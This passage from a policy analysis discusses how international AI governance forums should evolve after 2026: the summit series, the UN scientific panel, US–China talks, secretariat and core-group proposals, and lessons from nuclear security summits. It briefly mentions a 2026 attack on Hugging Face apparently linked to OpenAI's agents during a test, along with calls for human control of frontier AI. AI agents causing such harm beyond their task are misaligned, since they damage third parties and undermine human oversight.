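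This case is stronger than it was in 2024, but it underestimates how much the panel depends on the Report. Without the Report, the panel's members would have to read and judge the research on frontier risks themselves while also covering agriculture, child safety and many other subjects. They could do this with more staff and money, but the panel currently relies on voluntary contributions, and at the June briefing Bengio asked governments to pay for more in-person meetings.

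Ending the Report would also leave governments with one main international assessment of frontier risks, the UN panel's, written by people whom governments appoint. The panel members' terms end in early 2029, and governments that dislike its findings by then may push for more cautious successors. Governments have less power over the Report's writers, although Britain could stop paying them.

### The case for merging them

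If the two merged, the Report could become the panel's detailed yearly volume on frontier risks. A merger would also allow a single definition of loss of control and a single timetable, and the findings would reach every UN member state with the panel's authority.

The Report is useful partly because its writers can include findings that some experts dispute, without needing the agreement of 40 people. That would be hard to preserve under the UN panel's present methods, which would require them to negotiate many of those findings. Pouget and colleagues feared that too close a link would delay the scientists' report or pressure its writers to align their conclusions with the UN's.

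The secretariat would also be a problem. Most of the staff who organise the Report work at Britain's AI Security Institute. Governments wanted even the UN's own officials to give the panel only administrative help, and the EU asked in June for safeguards to keep outside organisations out of the panel's internal discussions. They would hardly accept British civil servants coordinating edits to the panel's text. The UN could hire its own specialists, but Pouget and colleagues thought the British institute's expertise would be hard to reproduce there.

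### The case for dividing the work

Keeping both makes sense only if they do different jobs. Dividing the subjects between them has not worked, because the panel covers frontier risks as well. It would be better for the panel to state what scientists from all regions can agree on, while the Report covers technical detail, disputed findings and where AI might be heading. Bengio told governments in June that their biggest blind spot was the range of ways the technology could develop. The Report's 2026 edition already has scenarios and forecasts on this.

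The division would also suit governments. Ireland's representative complained that the 2024 interim report's tone was "excessively negative", and India urged the panel in June to give AI's opportunities as much attention as its risks. Since the panel covers the benefits, the Report can concentrate on risks without leaving governments with a one-sided picture.

Pouget and colleagues suggested making such an arrangement official by having the UN sign a memorandum that asks the scientists for a yearly report and explains how it would use the findings. A formal link would help but is not essential. The British government commissioned the 2006 Stern Review on the economics of climate change, but the UN still took up its findings because they were good and relevant.

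The schedule suits this arrangement. The panel's next annual report is due for a UN meeting in New York in May 2027, a month before the Geneva summit. Publishing an edition of the Report early that year would give the panel's members time to use it, as they used the February 2026 edition.

Bengio seems to want independent assessments to continue. He pledged his support for them in New Delhi, according to Digital Watch's session summary, *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). But the Report's team would also have to publish more often, since the UN panel was the first of the two to respond to the most important incident of 2026. If that happens again, governments will have good reason to fund the panel.

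## Should the summits continue at all?

The summits have more competition than they had in 2023. Since July 2026 every UN member state has been able to discuss AI at the Global Dialogue, and in September the United States and China held direct talks about AI's risks. But neither has yet led AI companies to make promises with a deadline, as the Seoul summit did. That is a good enough reason to hold the two summits already planned, though not to continue the series indefinitely.

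### What governments would lose

When presidents and prime ministers attend a summit, their officials have to settle questions they could otherwise put off. Matthew Gill of the Institute for Government valued the Bletchley summit partly for the senior people it attracted. This argument was stronger in 2023, when few leaders were discussing frontier risks. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warned the UN Security Council about these risks, according to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*. Trump and Xi discussed AI at their meetings in September and November.

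Summits can also set deadlines. The Seoul deadline probably pushed several companies to publish safety frameworks, though others ignored it without penalty. The Paris and New Delhi declarations contain no comparable deadline, so a summit helps in this way only when its host asks for something specific.

Another advantage is that companies attend. They build the models, hold most of the evidence about them and would have to carry out any new safeguard. At the Global Dialogue, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti called for companies, researchers and civil society to take part alongside governments, as reported in Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). Critics of Bletchley objected that companies gain influence this way while civil society gets a lesser role. Their complaint has some basis, but it is a reason to invite more people rather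 than to exclude the companies, because most governments cannot inspect the models themselves.

The last argument is that rivals need somewhere to meet. In the Indian Express opinion article, an Indian defence and technology adviser cites UN talks on cyberattacks. An expert group that first met in 2004 had agreed 11 voluntary norms by 2015, such as not attacking another country's critical infrastructure. The talks later split into two rival tracks, but governments in both reaffirmed the norms in 2021. The adviser concludes that such norms are possible only when the main adversaries take part in the talks. He also warns that governments may not have a decade to agree on norms for AI.

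The summits have only partly succeeded in bringing the United States and China together. Britain left China out of the testing session at Bletchley Park, the United States refused to sign the Paris statement, and few Chinese participants came to New Delhi. Middle powers have gained more, because they can speak to American officials, Chinese officials and company heads at the same event, which few of them could arrange alone.

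### The case for ending or merging the series

Britain started the series to deal with frontier risks, but by the New Delhi summit governments no longer named any in their declaration. After the Seoul summit, CSIS described sceptics who feared this would happen. If the summits no longer address these risks, governments could stop holding them. The argument for continuing is that each host chooses its own agenda, so a later host can return to the subject. Switzerland's theme, "Bridging Innovation and Trust", allows for this but does not guarantee it.

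Critics can also say that the summits have turned into trade fairs. Paris had a business day, and New Delhi produced far more investment than binding commitments, according to Fortune. The UN already runs a big technology conference in Geneva, AI for Good, which had a record number of visitors in July 2026, according to Euronews' *AI for Good summit takes place in Geneva* (2026). Hosts might answer that business attracts leaders and executives. Bletchley Park is evidence against this, since Altman, Musk and Harris came to a meeting of about 150 people with no exhibition.

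The lack of follow-up is a more serious problem. In an assessment of the Global Dialogue, *The Internet Had a North Star* (Komaitis, 2026) quotes Elonnai Hickok of the Global Network Initiative, which brings together companies and human rights groups. She says that the summits and the Dialogue have "produced few sustained mechanisms for collective action", and blames a lack of shared objectives. Her criticism is also an argument against merging the summits into the Dialogue, because the merged meeting would have the same weakness. Hickok has an interest in the matter, since her organisation leads a project to develop a shared vision for AI governance.

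Cost and duplication matter most to small governments. A country that wants to attend both a UN meeting in New York in May 2027 and a summit in Geneva a month later may have to use the same two or three officials to prepare for them. Brazil's warning in June about fragmentation applies here.

*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) argues instead that only a distributed network of forums can respond to the pace of AI, and that governments should expand this network rather than consolidate it. The paper came out on the day the Paris summit opened, before the UN had created the Global Dialogue. Its argument works well for forums that do different jobs, as when safety institutes test models and the OECD collects evidence on policy, but it does little to justify two large meetings where ministers give similar speeches.

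### The first Global Dialogue

Governments could discuss AI at the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 without needing an invitation from a host. Komaitis considered it "far from a failure", because such a meeting would have been hard to imagine a few years earlier. However, he found that participants agreed on the need for governance but not on its purpose. The founders of the internet shared the aim of letting any network connect to any other, and he sees no comparable aim for AI.

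American and Chinese representatives came but were reluctant to make joint commitments. Companies and civil society had only a consultative role. Mahsa Alimardani of the human rights group WITNESS told Komaitis that some major frontier developers had not come. Delegates from developing countries raised access to computing power and the danger of being shut out of the new economy. Others acknowledged these points politely but did not make them central. Monopolies, job losses, mass surveillance and military uses got much less attention.

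Komaitis prefers the way the internet developed, with engineers writing standards and companies building services, so a UN meeting was always likely to disappoint him. Even so, his account suggests that governments would lose something by merging the summits into the Dialogue now. The Dialogue has a UN mandate and includes everyone, which gives its conclusions a legitimacy that no summit host can match. But the countries and companies that matter most for frontier risks made little effort there. They might try harder if it became the only forum, or they might stay away.

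### What the United States and China say they want

At the Security Council in September, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, rejected any centralised international control of AI. Trump also opposed "any form of globalist regulation" in Shenzhen in November, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. ("SI" stands for superintelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI.) He said the technology was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that people had to watch.

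After the same trip, Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as long as these did not destroy trillions of dollars of value, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. His administration has accepted voluntary promises by companies, a non-binding declaration in New Delhi and talks with China, but not an international body with authority over American companies. This is a point in favour of the summits, which have no authority over anyone, so an American government can attend without giving up anything it cares about.

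China says it wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. It presents AI as part of countries' right to develop and has proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, which many developing countries find attractive, according to The Indian Express. In November it issued a joint statement with the Netherlands supporting stronger multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the UN, El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي* reported. A state media commentary, China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), criticises technology and trade barriers between the two countries and says AI must stay under human control.

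China gives up little by supporting UN governance as long as the UN has no inspectors. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argues that China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to its companies' model weights and training methods. In Geneva, China was as cautious as the United States about joint commitments.

Prominent Chinese experts also oppose slowing AI down. They met in Hong Kong after Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, published essays on 30 November calling for more caution. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that development came first and that restrictions should apply to systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a research institute on AI strategy, suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports modelled on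 those in civil aviation, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Their views suggest that China might accept some safety measures even if it rejects a slowdown, though these are not official positions.

### The US–China dialogue

In September the United States and China held the first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism, led by the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, during talks in the United States (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Trump and Xi then agreed at the White House to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). The White House said the next meeting would take place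 by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the two sides wanted to prevent misunderstandings and alert each other to serious incidents. They also expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing before release was the subject of the Bletchley session that excluded China, so the dialogue may achieve something on this topic that the summits never did. Gilad Abiri argues in a Caixin opinion article, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

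Their presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should start without a person involved. He called this one of the main achievements of the trip (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). But VOA did not find the agreement in any written statement from the talks. China's foreign ministry mentioned only preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, not specific military limits, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

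It is also unclear what counts as human involvement, which could range from a commander approving a whole operation once to confirming every strike. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The nearest precedent is from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers far more military activity but is much less precise.

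The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (UDN). By 4 December there appeared to be no public account of its outcome, or even confirmation that it had taken place.

The incident channel has gaps too. Public statements leave unclear who would staff it and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government also cannot warn another about an incident that the company responsible has not noticed or reported. OpenAI needed a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended to connect it to its own agents.

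Because the dialogue is part of the trade talks, a dispute over tariffs could interrupt it. The talks have not eased competition over technology. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips. Still, even a narrow agreement between the two countries would cover most frontier AI development.

### The alternatives compared

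The G7 and China's own forums are the other main options. G7 governments have already agreed a code of conduct for AI developers, and seven allies can negotiate details more easily than 90 governments. But a G7 agreement leaves out China and India. China holds the World AI Conference in Shanghai every year, and its proposed cooperation organisation would also give it a permanent institution. If the American and Chinese camps each rely on their own forums, they may adopt separate standards. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing for a July meeting, is about this growing split.

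| Forum | Who takes part | What it can do that a summit cannot | What a summit can do that it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogue | All UN member states, with others as consultants | Give every country a seat by right | Get companies to make promises as full participants |
| G7 | Seven industrial democracies and the EU | Work out details among allies | Include China and India |
| World AI Conference and the proposed cooperation organisation | Countries and companies that accept China's invitation | Tie China to an institution it designed | Attract governments that distrust a Chinese-led body |
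| US–China dialogue | Two governments | Discuss military AI and exchange confidential warnings | Give anyone else a say |

None of these forums can yet replace the summits for getting companies to make promises in front of many governments, but several could work together. Global Partners Digital (2026), a digital rights organisation, reports that people at the New Delhi summit named the G7, the OECD, the Global Dialogue and the Swiss summit as places to work on "red lines", meaning things that nobody should build or do with AI.

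The Geneva and Emirati summits should therefore go ahead, but governments should judge them by whether anyone makes a specific commitment with a deadline. If neither summit produces one, the case for another summit would be weak, and the Dialogue would be a better use of ministers' time because it at least includes everyone.

### Does rapid progress need a crisis?

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude in a March 2026 Chatham House paper that "better-designed summits or clearer sets of principles" cannot remove the main obstacles to international agreement on AI. In their view, the United States has no reason to restrict its AI industry through an international agreement when it can regulate at home, and China will not open its companies' models to inspection. Middle powers worry about losing access to the technology, and private companies far outspend governments. The paper suggests that rapid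 progress may become possible only when the consequences of inaction are too serious.

They explicitly do not want a crisis, and they accept that limited cooperation is possible on narrow subjects. They mainly want governments to prepare, because those unprepared when a crisis comes will have to accept rules written by others.

They point to past crises in which experts had understood the risks long before, but governments acted only after something went wrong. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 led to international norms on nuclear safety. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to the Financial Stability Board and stricter rules for banks. After WannaCry, malicious software that locked computers around the world in 2017, governments strengthened their national cyber authorities. They also include a case that governments handled badly, the disjointed response to COVID-19.

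A few well-known cases cannot prove that a crisis is necessary. The UN's cyber norms are a partial counterexample, because governments agreed on them two years before WannaCry. But the norms are voluntary and took about 11 years to agree on, so they support the narrower claim that governments rarely make rapid, binding agreements without a shock.

The incidents of summer 2026 allow a first test. After the attack on Hugging Face in July, governments did more about AI risks than in the previous year. The United States and China agreed on their incident channel, and six American companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Twenty countries and the EU called for AI to stay under human control, possibly with a global oversight body. California sued OpenAI. Trump's language also changed. He was reluctant to add guardrails in September, but in November he announced that he and Xi had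 agreed on "joint guardrails".

Governments did not agree on any binding international rule or on the thresholds ministers had promised in Seoul. The United States, China and India did not sign the 20 countries' call. No government appears to have proposed bringing the Geneva summit forward. The steps governments did take may also have had other causes. The dialogue began inside trade talks, and neither side has explained how much the July attack contributed to it.

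Governments adopted a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl disaster. Almost five months after the attack on Hugging Face, they had only one channel between two countries, with no published rules. But the attack did far less damage than Chernobyl, so it may not have been the kind of crisis Wilkinson and colleagues had in mind. Their claim is hard to disprove, because they can always say that a failed response means the crisis was too small. The summer's events are consistent with their argument but give it little support.

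Waiting for a bigger crisis would be a bad plan. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that fatal mistakes by military AI would recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". He wanted governments to work out the dangerous scenarios beforehand.

The Chatham House paper's more useful finding is that governments usually respond to crises by making rapid use of existing mechanisms, and seldom create new ones. The paper recommends preparing draft treaties, setting up confidential channels between governments and giving AI safety institutes a formal role in emergencies. The events of 2026 support the finding. American and Chinese officials could start talking quickly because they already had regular trade talks, and the UN panel could publish a paper on the attack because its members were already at work. The summit series had no permanent staff who could respond, and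 its next meeting was 11 months away.

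## How should the summits be organised?

Switzerland and the other hosts could give the summit series a small permanent team and a shared plan without negotiating a treaty. Agreeing on a core group of countries to deal with frontier AI would be much harder, and the most detailed proposal for such a group leaves out Switzerland.

Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) make that proposal in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a memo that appeared on the preprint server arXiv in January 2026. But they wrote it before the Paris summit, so they took Bletchley and Seoul as their models and could not consider the American refusal to sign the Paris statement or the first Global Dialogue.

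The 30 authors include Bengio, two employees of Google DeepMind, and Henry de Zoete, who advised Sunak on AI and led Britain's work on the Bletchley summit. Organisers of earlier summits also took part in a workshop for the memo. Velasco and colleagues know firsthand how the summits worked, but some of them were judging their own project when they called the first two a success. Not every author supports every recommendation.

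### Five choices

| Choice | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Fixed rotation; bidding and a vote; turns for each region; joint hosting | Regions take turns, and core countries within the region bid |
| Secretariat | A small team from the host; a core team that stays for several summits; an independent permanent body | A core team that stays for several summits |
| Participants | Whoever the host invites; countries that meet set criteria; a permanent core plus guests; all countries | Two tracks, one for a core group and one for a wider group |
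| Agenda | The host decides; parallel working groups; three successive hosts plan together; a steering committee | Three successive hosts plan together, with a committee of core members |
| Frequency | Yearly, with online work in between; about every six months; yearly, with an interim meeting | Yearly, with an interim meeting |

In most of these choices, the more freedom a host has, the less continuity there is between summits. If the host runs everything with its own staff, knowledge disappears when the next country takes over. An independent secretariat would keep the best records, but governments would have to negotiate its powers and pay for it. They might also distrust the organisation that housed it. China, for example, might distrust the OECD because it is not a member.

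A fixed hosting rotation like the G7's lets everyone plan ahead, but a country's turn may come when it isn't ready. Bidding favours committed hosts, but also rich ones. Velasco and colleagues wanted the core group to choose each host two years in advance and to prefer neutral places, so that rival powers would attend.

The proposed model for the agenda is the EU's presidency, in which three successive countries agree on an 18-month programme. The core countries' committee would set the agenda for frontier AI, and the host would set the rest. The host would also keep final authority over what its summit produces, so it is unclear who would win a dispute between the two.

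The first two summits were six months apart, which Velasco and colleagues thought left little time to carry out old promises or prepare new ones. The 16-month gap between New Delhi and Geneva is too long. An interim meeting halfway through it would have fallen in October 2026, three months after the attack on Hugging Face. Ministers and officials could have discussed the attack there instead of waiting until June 2027.

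### One track for frontier AI and one for public benefits

Velasco and colleagues considered three possible scopes for the summits: the governance of the most capable AI systems, the same subject plus the benefits of those systems, or AI policy in general, as in Paris. They chose the second. They argued that no other international forum was devoted to the most capable systems, and that a general agenda would bring in many more technology companies and draw the summits into other disputes, such as the one over regulating social media.

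The first track would cover frontier AI, including risks that cross borders and ways to make national rules compatible. A core group of governments would run it. Leading AI companies would take part, as observers if governments did not want them as members. Any political declaration from a summit should come mainly from this track. The second track would be open to many more countries and cover how AI can serve the public, for example by speeding up scientific discovery.

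The suggested criteria for the core group are a country's AI capabilities, its legal authority over leading developers, its concentration of experts, and its existing or planned regulation. Using these criteria, Velasco and colleagues listed 16 potential members: Australia, Canada, China, the European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

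The history of the summits since Seoul supports having a separate, standing track. With one, somebody would have had to finish the Seoul ministers' work on risk thresholds or admit to dropping it. India could still have made access to AI the main subject in New Delhi, because the host would control the second track.

### Who would be left out?

Under these rules, only core members could host a summit, so Switzerland could not host the one in Geneva. That is odd, because Switzerland is among the best examples of a neutral venue.

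No African or Latin American country is on the list either. The summits would rotate between regions but never be held in these two, although Velasco and colleagues give Africa as an example of a region that could take a turn. Even Kenya, a founding member of the network of safety institutes, would have no say on frontier AI. The list was only a suggestion, and Velasco and colleagues wanted governments to review the criteria periodically.

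The criteria are also loose enough to justify a different list. A workshop described in the Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) named Brazil, Kenya and South Korea as instructive examples of new AI regulation, but only South Korea is in the proposed core.

Velasco and colleagues defend the small group by arguing that it can reach agreement more easily and that poorer countries already have a voice in global institutions. The Global Dialogue has strengthened this defence. But countries that never train a frontier model still depend on those who do to make the models safe. In New Delhi, the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, urged smaller nations to "organise" so that a few major powers would not control AI governance, according to BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*. His government is unlikely to use its summit to found a club of AI powers.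 Two or three rotating seats for regions without a core member would meet part of the objection and keep the group small.

### Would the core countries accept it?

The core would include China in the discussions that Britain kept it out of at Bletchley. This looked less far-fetched by the end of 2026, because American and Chinese officials had begun to discuss AI incidents and testing. But they are doing so in their own talks, which do not require the core's 14 other members.

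The other members have reasons to join and to be wary. EU leaders planned to discuss "AI sovereignty" in Dublin in November, after the American restrictions on Anthropic's models in June, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026). A shared forum would give them a place to object to such restrictions. The American government can choose its own partners. It deepened its cooperation with the Emirates at a separate event in Washington that same month, according to Gulf News' *UAE, US deepen AI and technology partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026).

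The United States would probably attend a regular meeting without formal powers, but the Trump administration seems less likely to let a committee that includes China decide what a summit discusses. Even if both countries joined, they might agree on as little about severe risks as they did in New Delhi. Velasco and colleagues themselves considered lasting political will more important than any particular design.

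### What the nuclear security summits did

President Barack Obama started a series of summits to keep terrorists from getting the materials for a nuclear bomb. Leaders met in Washington in 2010, Seoul in 2012, The Hague in 2014 and Washington again in 2016. Like the AI summits, these meetings were not held under a treaty.

In *The Nuclear Security Summits*, Holgate, who led the American preparations, recalls that her team chose about 50 countries from every continent. The countries were far from like-minded, but together they held more than 98% of the world's weapons-usable uranium and plutonium. Nobody has an equally simple measure for deciding which countries matter most for frontier AI.

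Even that group was too large for much discussion. Tobey (2016) calculated in *Descending From the Summit* that ten-minute speeches by every head of delegation at the first meeting would have taken more than eight hours. With about 118 countries at the New Delhi AI summit, they would have taken almost 20 hours.

The organisers therefore asked each government to bring its own promise, called a "house gift", instead of relying on one text that everyone had to accept. A government might promise to remove dangerous material or convert a research reactor to a fuel less useful for bombs. Later, groups of governments made joint promises called "gift baskets". Each basket had between three and 35 countries, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Keeping tabs on nuclear security commitments*. Governments also reported what they had done about earlier promises.

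Holgate counts 935 national commitments and says that many produced irreversible results. Ratifications of an amendment strengthening the main treaty on protecting nuclear material quadrupled after 2009, and the amendment came into force in 2016. Some of this would have happened anyway. Many projects were already under way, and Tobey says the summits got them final approval because leaders wanted something to announce.

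Countries that had not been invited to the nuclear security summits resented them. These countries refused to build on the summits' conclusions when governments met on nuclear security in December 2016, according to CSIS's *Lessons from the Nuclear Security Summit*. Attention also faded once leaders stopped meeting. Holgate reports that in 2024 delegations at the International Atomic Energy Agency could not agree on a final statement. A core group on AI could face the same resistance if it tried to take its agreements to the UN.

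A country that guards its uranium better becomes safer even if nobody else acts, and Tobey points out that it loses nothing by going first. The comparison with AI is limited because a country or company that holds back a model may fall behind its rivals. House gifts would therefore be better suited to measures that carry less of this risk, such as funding a safety institute, reporting incidents or joining shared tests.

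Gift baskets could also avoid much of the quarrel over membership. Countries willing to test models together could promise at Geneva to do so, and Kenya could join them without anyone having to decide whether it is an AI power. The Frontier AI Safety Commitments already work similarly, with companies in place of governments.

### Would a secretariat cost the summits their leaders?

Velasco and colleagues admit that the standard procedures they propose could make hosting less attractive and reduce leaders' interest. A president or prime minister puts effort into a summit partly because it can serve the country's interests.

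How much a secretariat would discourage hosts depends on what it does. Few leaders would want to host a summit whose themes somebody else had chosen. But a team that keeps records, follows up promises and advises the next host would take nothing away from a leader and would save the host's officials work. The core team in the memo is close to this, but the committee that sets the frontier agenda is more likely to discourage hosts.

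Leaders can also lose interest in summits that have no secretariat. Tobey reports that the Belgian diplomat who prepared four nuclear security summits for four different leaders spoke of "unavoidable summit fatigue". The UN climate conferences have a permanent secretariat, and leaders still come when there is an important agreement to conclude.

### What civil society groups want

Hickok and colleagues want to change who makes the decisions. In March 2026 they described a "participation paradox", in which organisers invite civil society groups to speak on more and more panels but exclude them from setting the agenda. The Paris organisers created a steering committee and working groups that included outsiders, with mixed results. India put civil society sessions on the official programme in New Delhi, but these had little connection with what governments decided. Hickok and colleagues propose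 "mingled tracks", where governments, companies and civil society deliberate together.

This conflicts with the two-track plan, which includes companies in the frontier track but not civil society. The plan would make permanent the arrangement at Bletchley, where only governments and companies agreed the statement on testing. Companies need to attend, but that is no reason to exclude people who can check what they say. A session on frontier risks would be better informed if it included the METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack.

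A larger role for civil society would probably widen the agenda again. More than 65 people joined the Global Network Initiative's online workshop in May 2026. Every regional group wanted human rights to come first, and participants also raised biometric surveillance, data centres' water use and rare earth mining. These are real problems, but a two-day summit that covered them all would have little time for frontier risks. Someone would also have to decide which organisations could take part.

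A host could instead take proposals from anyone and explain publicly what it did with them. The Global Network Initiative's *From Delhi to Geneva* recommends a public collection of submissions, with summaries of how they influenced decisions. It also recommends help with visas and travel costs, without which many groups from poorer countries cannot get to Geneva.

Switzerland has done part of this. In *From New Delhi to Geneva*, the Swiss ambassador Schneider (2026) said in February that the focus was still undecided and invited ideas. The government then asked a non-governmental organisation to run a launch workshop with 40 participants (ICT4Peace, 2026). The organisers also received 55 written submissions and sent a report to the government in April (Digital Watch, *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available*). By 8 July Swiss officials had announced two priorities, prosperity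 through AI and the trustworthy use of AI (Rediff, *Switzerland To Lead Global AI Governance Discussions In 2027*, 2026). There appears to be no public explanation of how the submissions affected that choice. More consultations will follow before the summit, but participants will be discussing priorities the government has already set.

### Keeping track of promises

The two camps largely agree on follow-up. Velasco and colleagues wanted interim meetings to check progress. Participants in the Global Network Initiative's workshop wanted a public register with a named owner and deadline for every promise, reviews between summits and some independent monitoring. One model they discussed was the UN's periodic review of each country's human rights record, with traffic-light colours to show progress. Some hoped for a system like the Initiative's own, but accepted that a simple register was a more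 realistic start.

A register would have made the Seoul ministers' plan for thresholds harder to forget, but it could not have forced anyone to carry out the plan, just as METR's public list has not made every company publish a safety framework. A register would also do little for a text like the New Delhi Declaration, in which governments mostly took note of projects. Its main benefit might come earlier, during drafting, when negotiators would have to write down who will keep each promise and by when.

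### How close is the present arrangement to a troika?

In a troika, the previous, current and next hosts prepare a summit together. The G20 works this way, and the AI summits have been moving towards it without a formal decision. Britain co-chaired the Seoul summit after hosting the first one, and India co-chaired the Paris summit a year before hosting its own.

Switzerland has worked with the hosts of the summits before and after its own. When it offered to host in June 2025, the government told its departments to cooperate with India (Swiss Federal Council, *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027*, 2025). The departments had finished preparing the offer and secured the money before the New Delhi summit opened (Swiss Federal Council, *AI Summit 2027*, 2026). Switzerland therefore had almost two years to prepare, even though it was confirmed as host only 16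 months before the event. India is still involved, and on 1 December 2026 the office of its government's chief scientific adviser helped to organise a preparatory meeting in Bengaluru on public AI infrastructure (Business News This Week, *India and Switzerland Explore Partnership to Build*).

The Emirates' role is less clear. Parmelin called the country "a partner for the Geneva Summit", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Switzerland to host 2027 AI Summit in Geneva; UAE in 2028*. The Emirati state news agency said the country would co-chair the meeting (WAM's *UAE strengthens its global leadership as host of 2028 AI Summit* (2026)). Neither explained how the two governments would divide the decisions. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications did not mention the Emirates in August when it announced that Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, would help shape the summit.

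So far Switzerland appears to have dealt with India and the Emirates separately. The three have published no joint programme, and there is no sign of a team that will stay on after the Geneva summit. The Emirates' announcement in February 2026 gave about two years' notice, as Velasco and colleagues recommended, but nobody has yet agreed to host after 2028. Swiss officials told the Global Network Initiative's workshop that Japan had expressed interest, and that they were considering how to make the series more permanent without duplicating other forums.

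A troika would not be enough by itself, because its members change. The troika for Geneva would be India, Switzerland and the Emirates, none of which hosted the summits where governments and companies made their main promises on frontier AI. Britain, South Korea and France would have left. A few officials who stayed from one summit to the next could keep those promises on the agenda. If the three governments each lent one or two people, these officials could start before Geneva and hand over a working register to the Emirates.

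## What should the summit agenda be from Geneva 2027 on?

Governments should use the Geneva summit to agree on how companies report serious AI incidents. Ministers could settle much of this in two days, and the Swiss programme leaves room for it. Creating an international oversight body or slowing AI development would need a treaty, or an agreement between the few countries with frontier AI companies.

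### The Swiss plan

The summit will take place at Palexpo, an exhibition centre in Geneva. The Swiss government's fullest account of its plans is *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (August 2026). The Federal Council chose two priorities under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust": AI as "a driver of prosperity and progress for all", and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI". It hoped for partnerships and joint initiatives that would outlast the summit, but did not name any.

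Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of CERN, coordinates the preparations as the government's delegate. She brings in senior participants and can suggest what the summit should produce.

The main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs. In 2025 the Swiss Federal Council expected the existing budget and outside contributors to cover this, with no additional federal spending. Sponsors may not influence the summit's strategy, official agenda or political results. That rule is sensible, but it doesn't settle whether sponsors can buy speaking slots at side events, or whether the public will learn how much each one paid. Albert Rösti said in September that the summit would succeed despite a rather small budget, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). The small budget may even help, since Switzerland can hardly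 copy the huge event in New Delhi.

The preparatory "Road to Geneva" events are open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. One, on 10 November, dealt with how middle powers depend on American and Chinese AI (C4DT's *AI Sovereignty*). The summit will be held back to back with AI for Good, which Switzerland co-hosts with the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency (NDTV). Visitors can see practical uses of AI at AI for Good, so ministers need not spend the summit on demonstrations.

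Human rights have become less prominent in Switzerland's plans for the summit. In June 2025 the government wanted the summit to highlight international law and fundamental rights. That November, *Switzerland plans AI summit in Geneva in 2027* (2025), from the export promotion agency Switzerland Global Enterprise, still listed human rights as one focus. The August 2026 announcement mentions neither international law nor rights. Swiss officials have instead stressed stable processes for international discussions on AI, without explaining what these would be.

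The phrase "safe use" could also narrow the agenda. A summit about the use of AI could easily leave out what happens inside AI companies, such as the test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. But the Swiss Federal Office of Communications says the framework is open enough to accommodate new developments, so the organisers can still add AI testing and development to the agenda.

### Safety of frontier AI

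*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is the most prominent request from governments for a safety agenda. President Alexander Stubb launched it on 21 September with Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, as leaders gathered at the UN. Twenty countries and the EU backed it at first, and 21 countries had backed it by the next day, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

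The leaders want compulsory tests before companies release a model, and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also want UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, let states verify that others follow them, and bring states together when models cross certain capability thresholds (CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards*).

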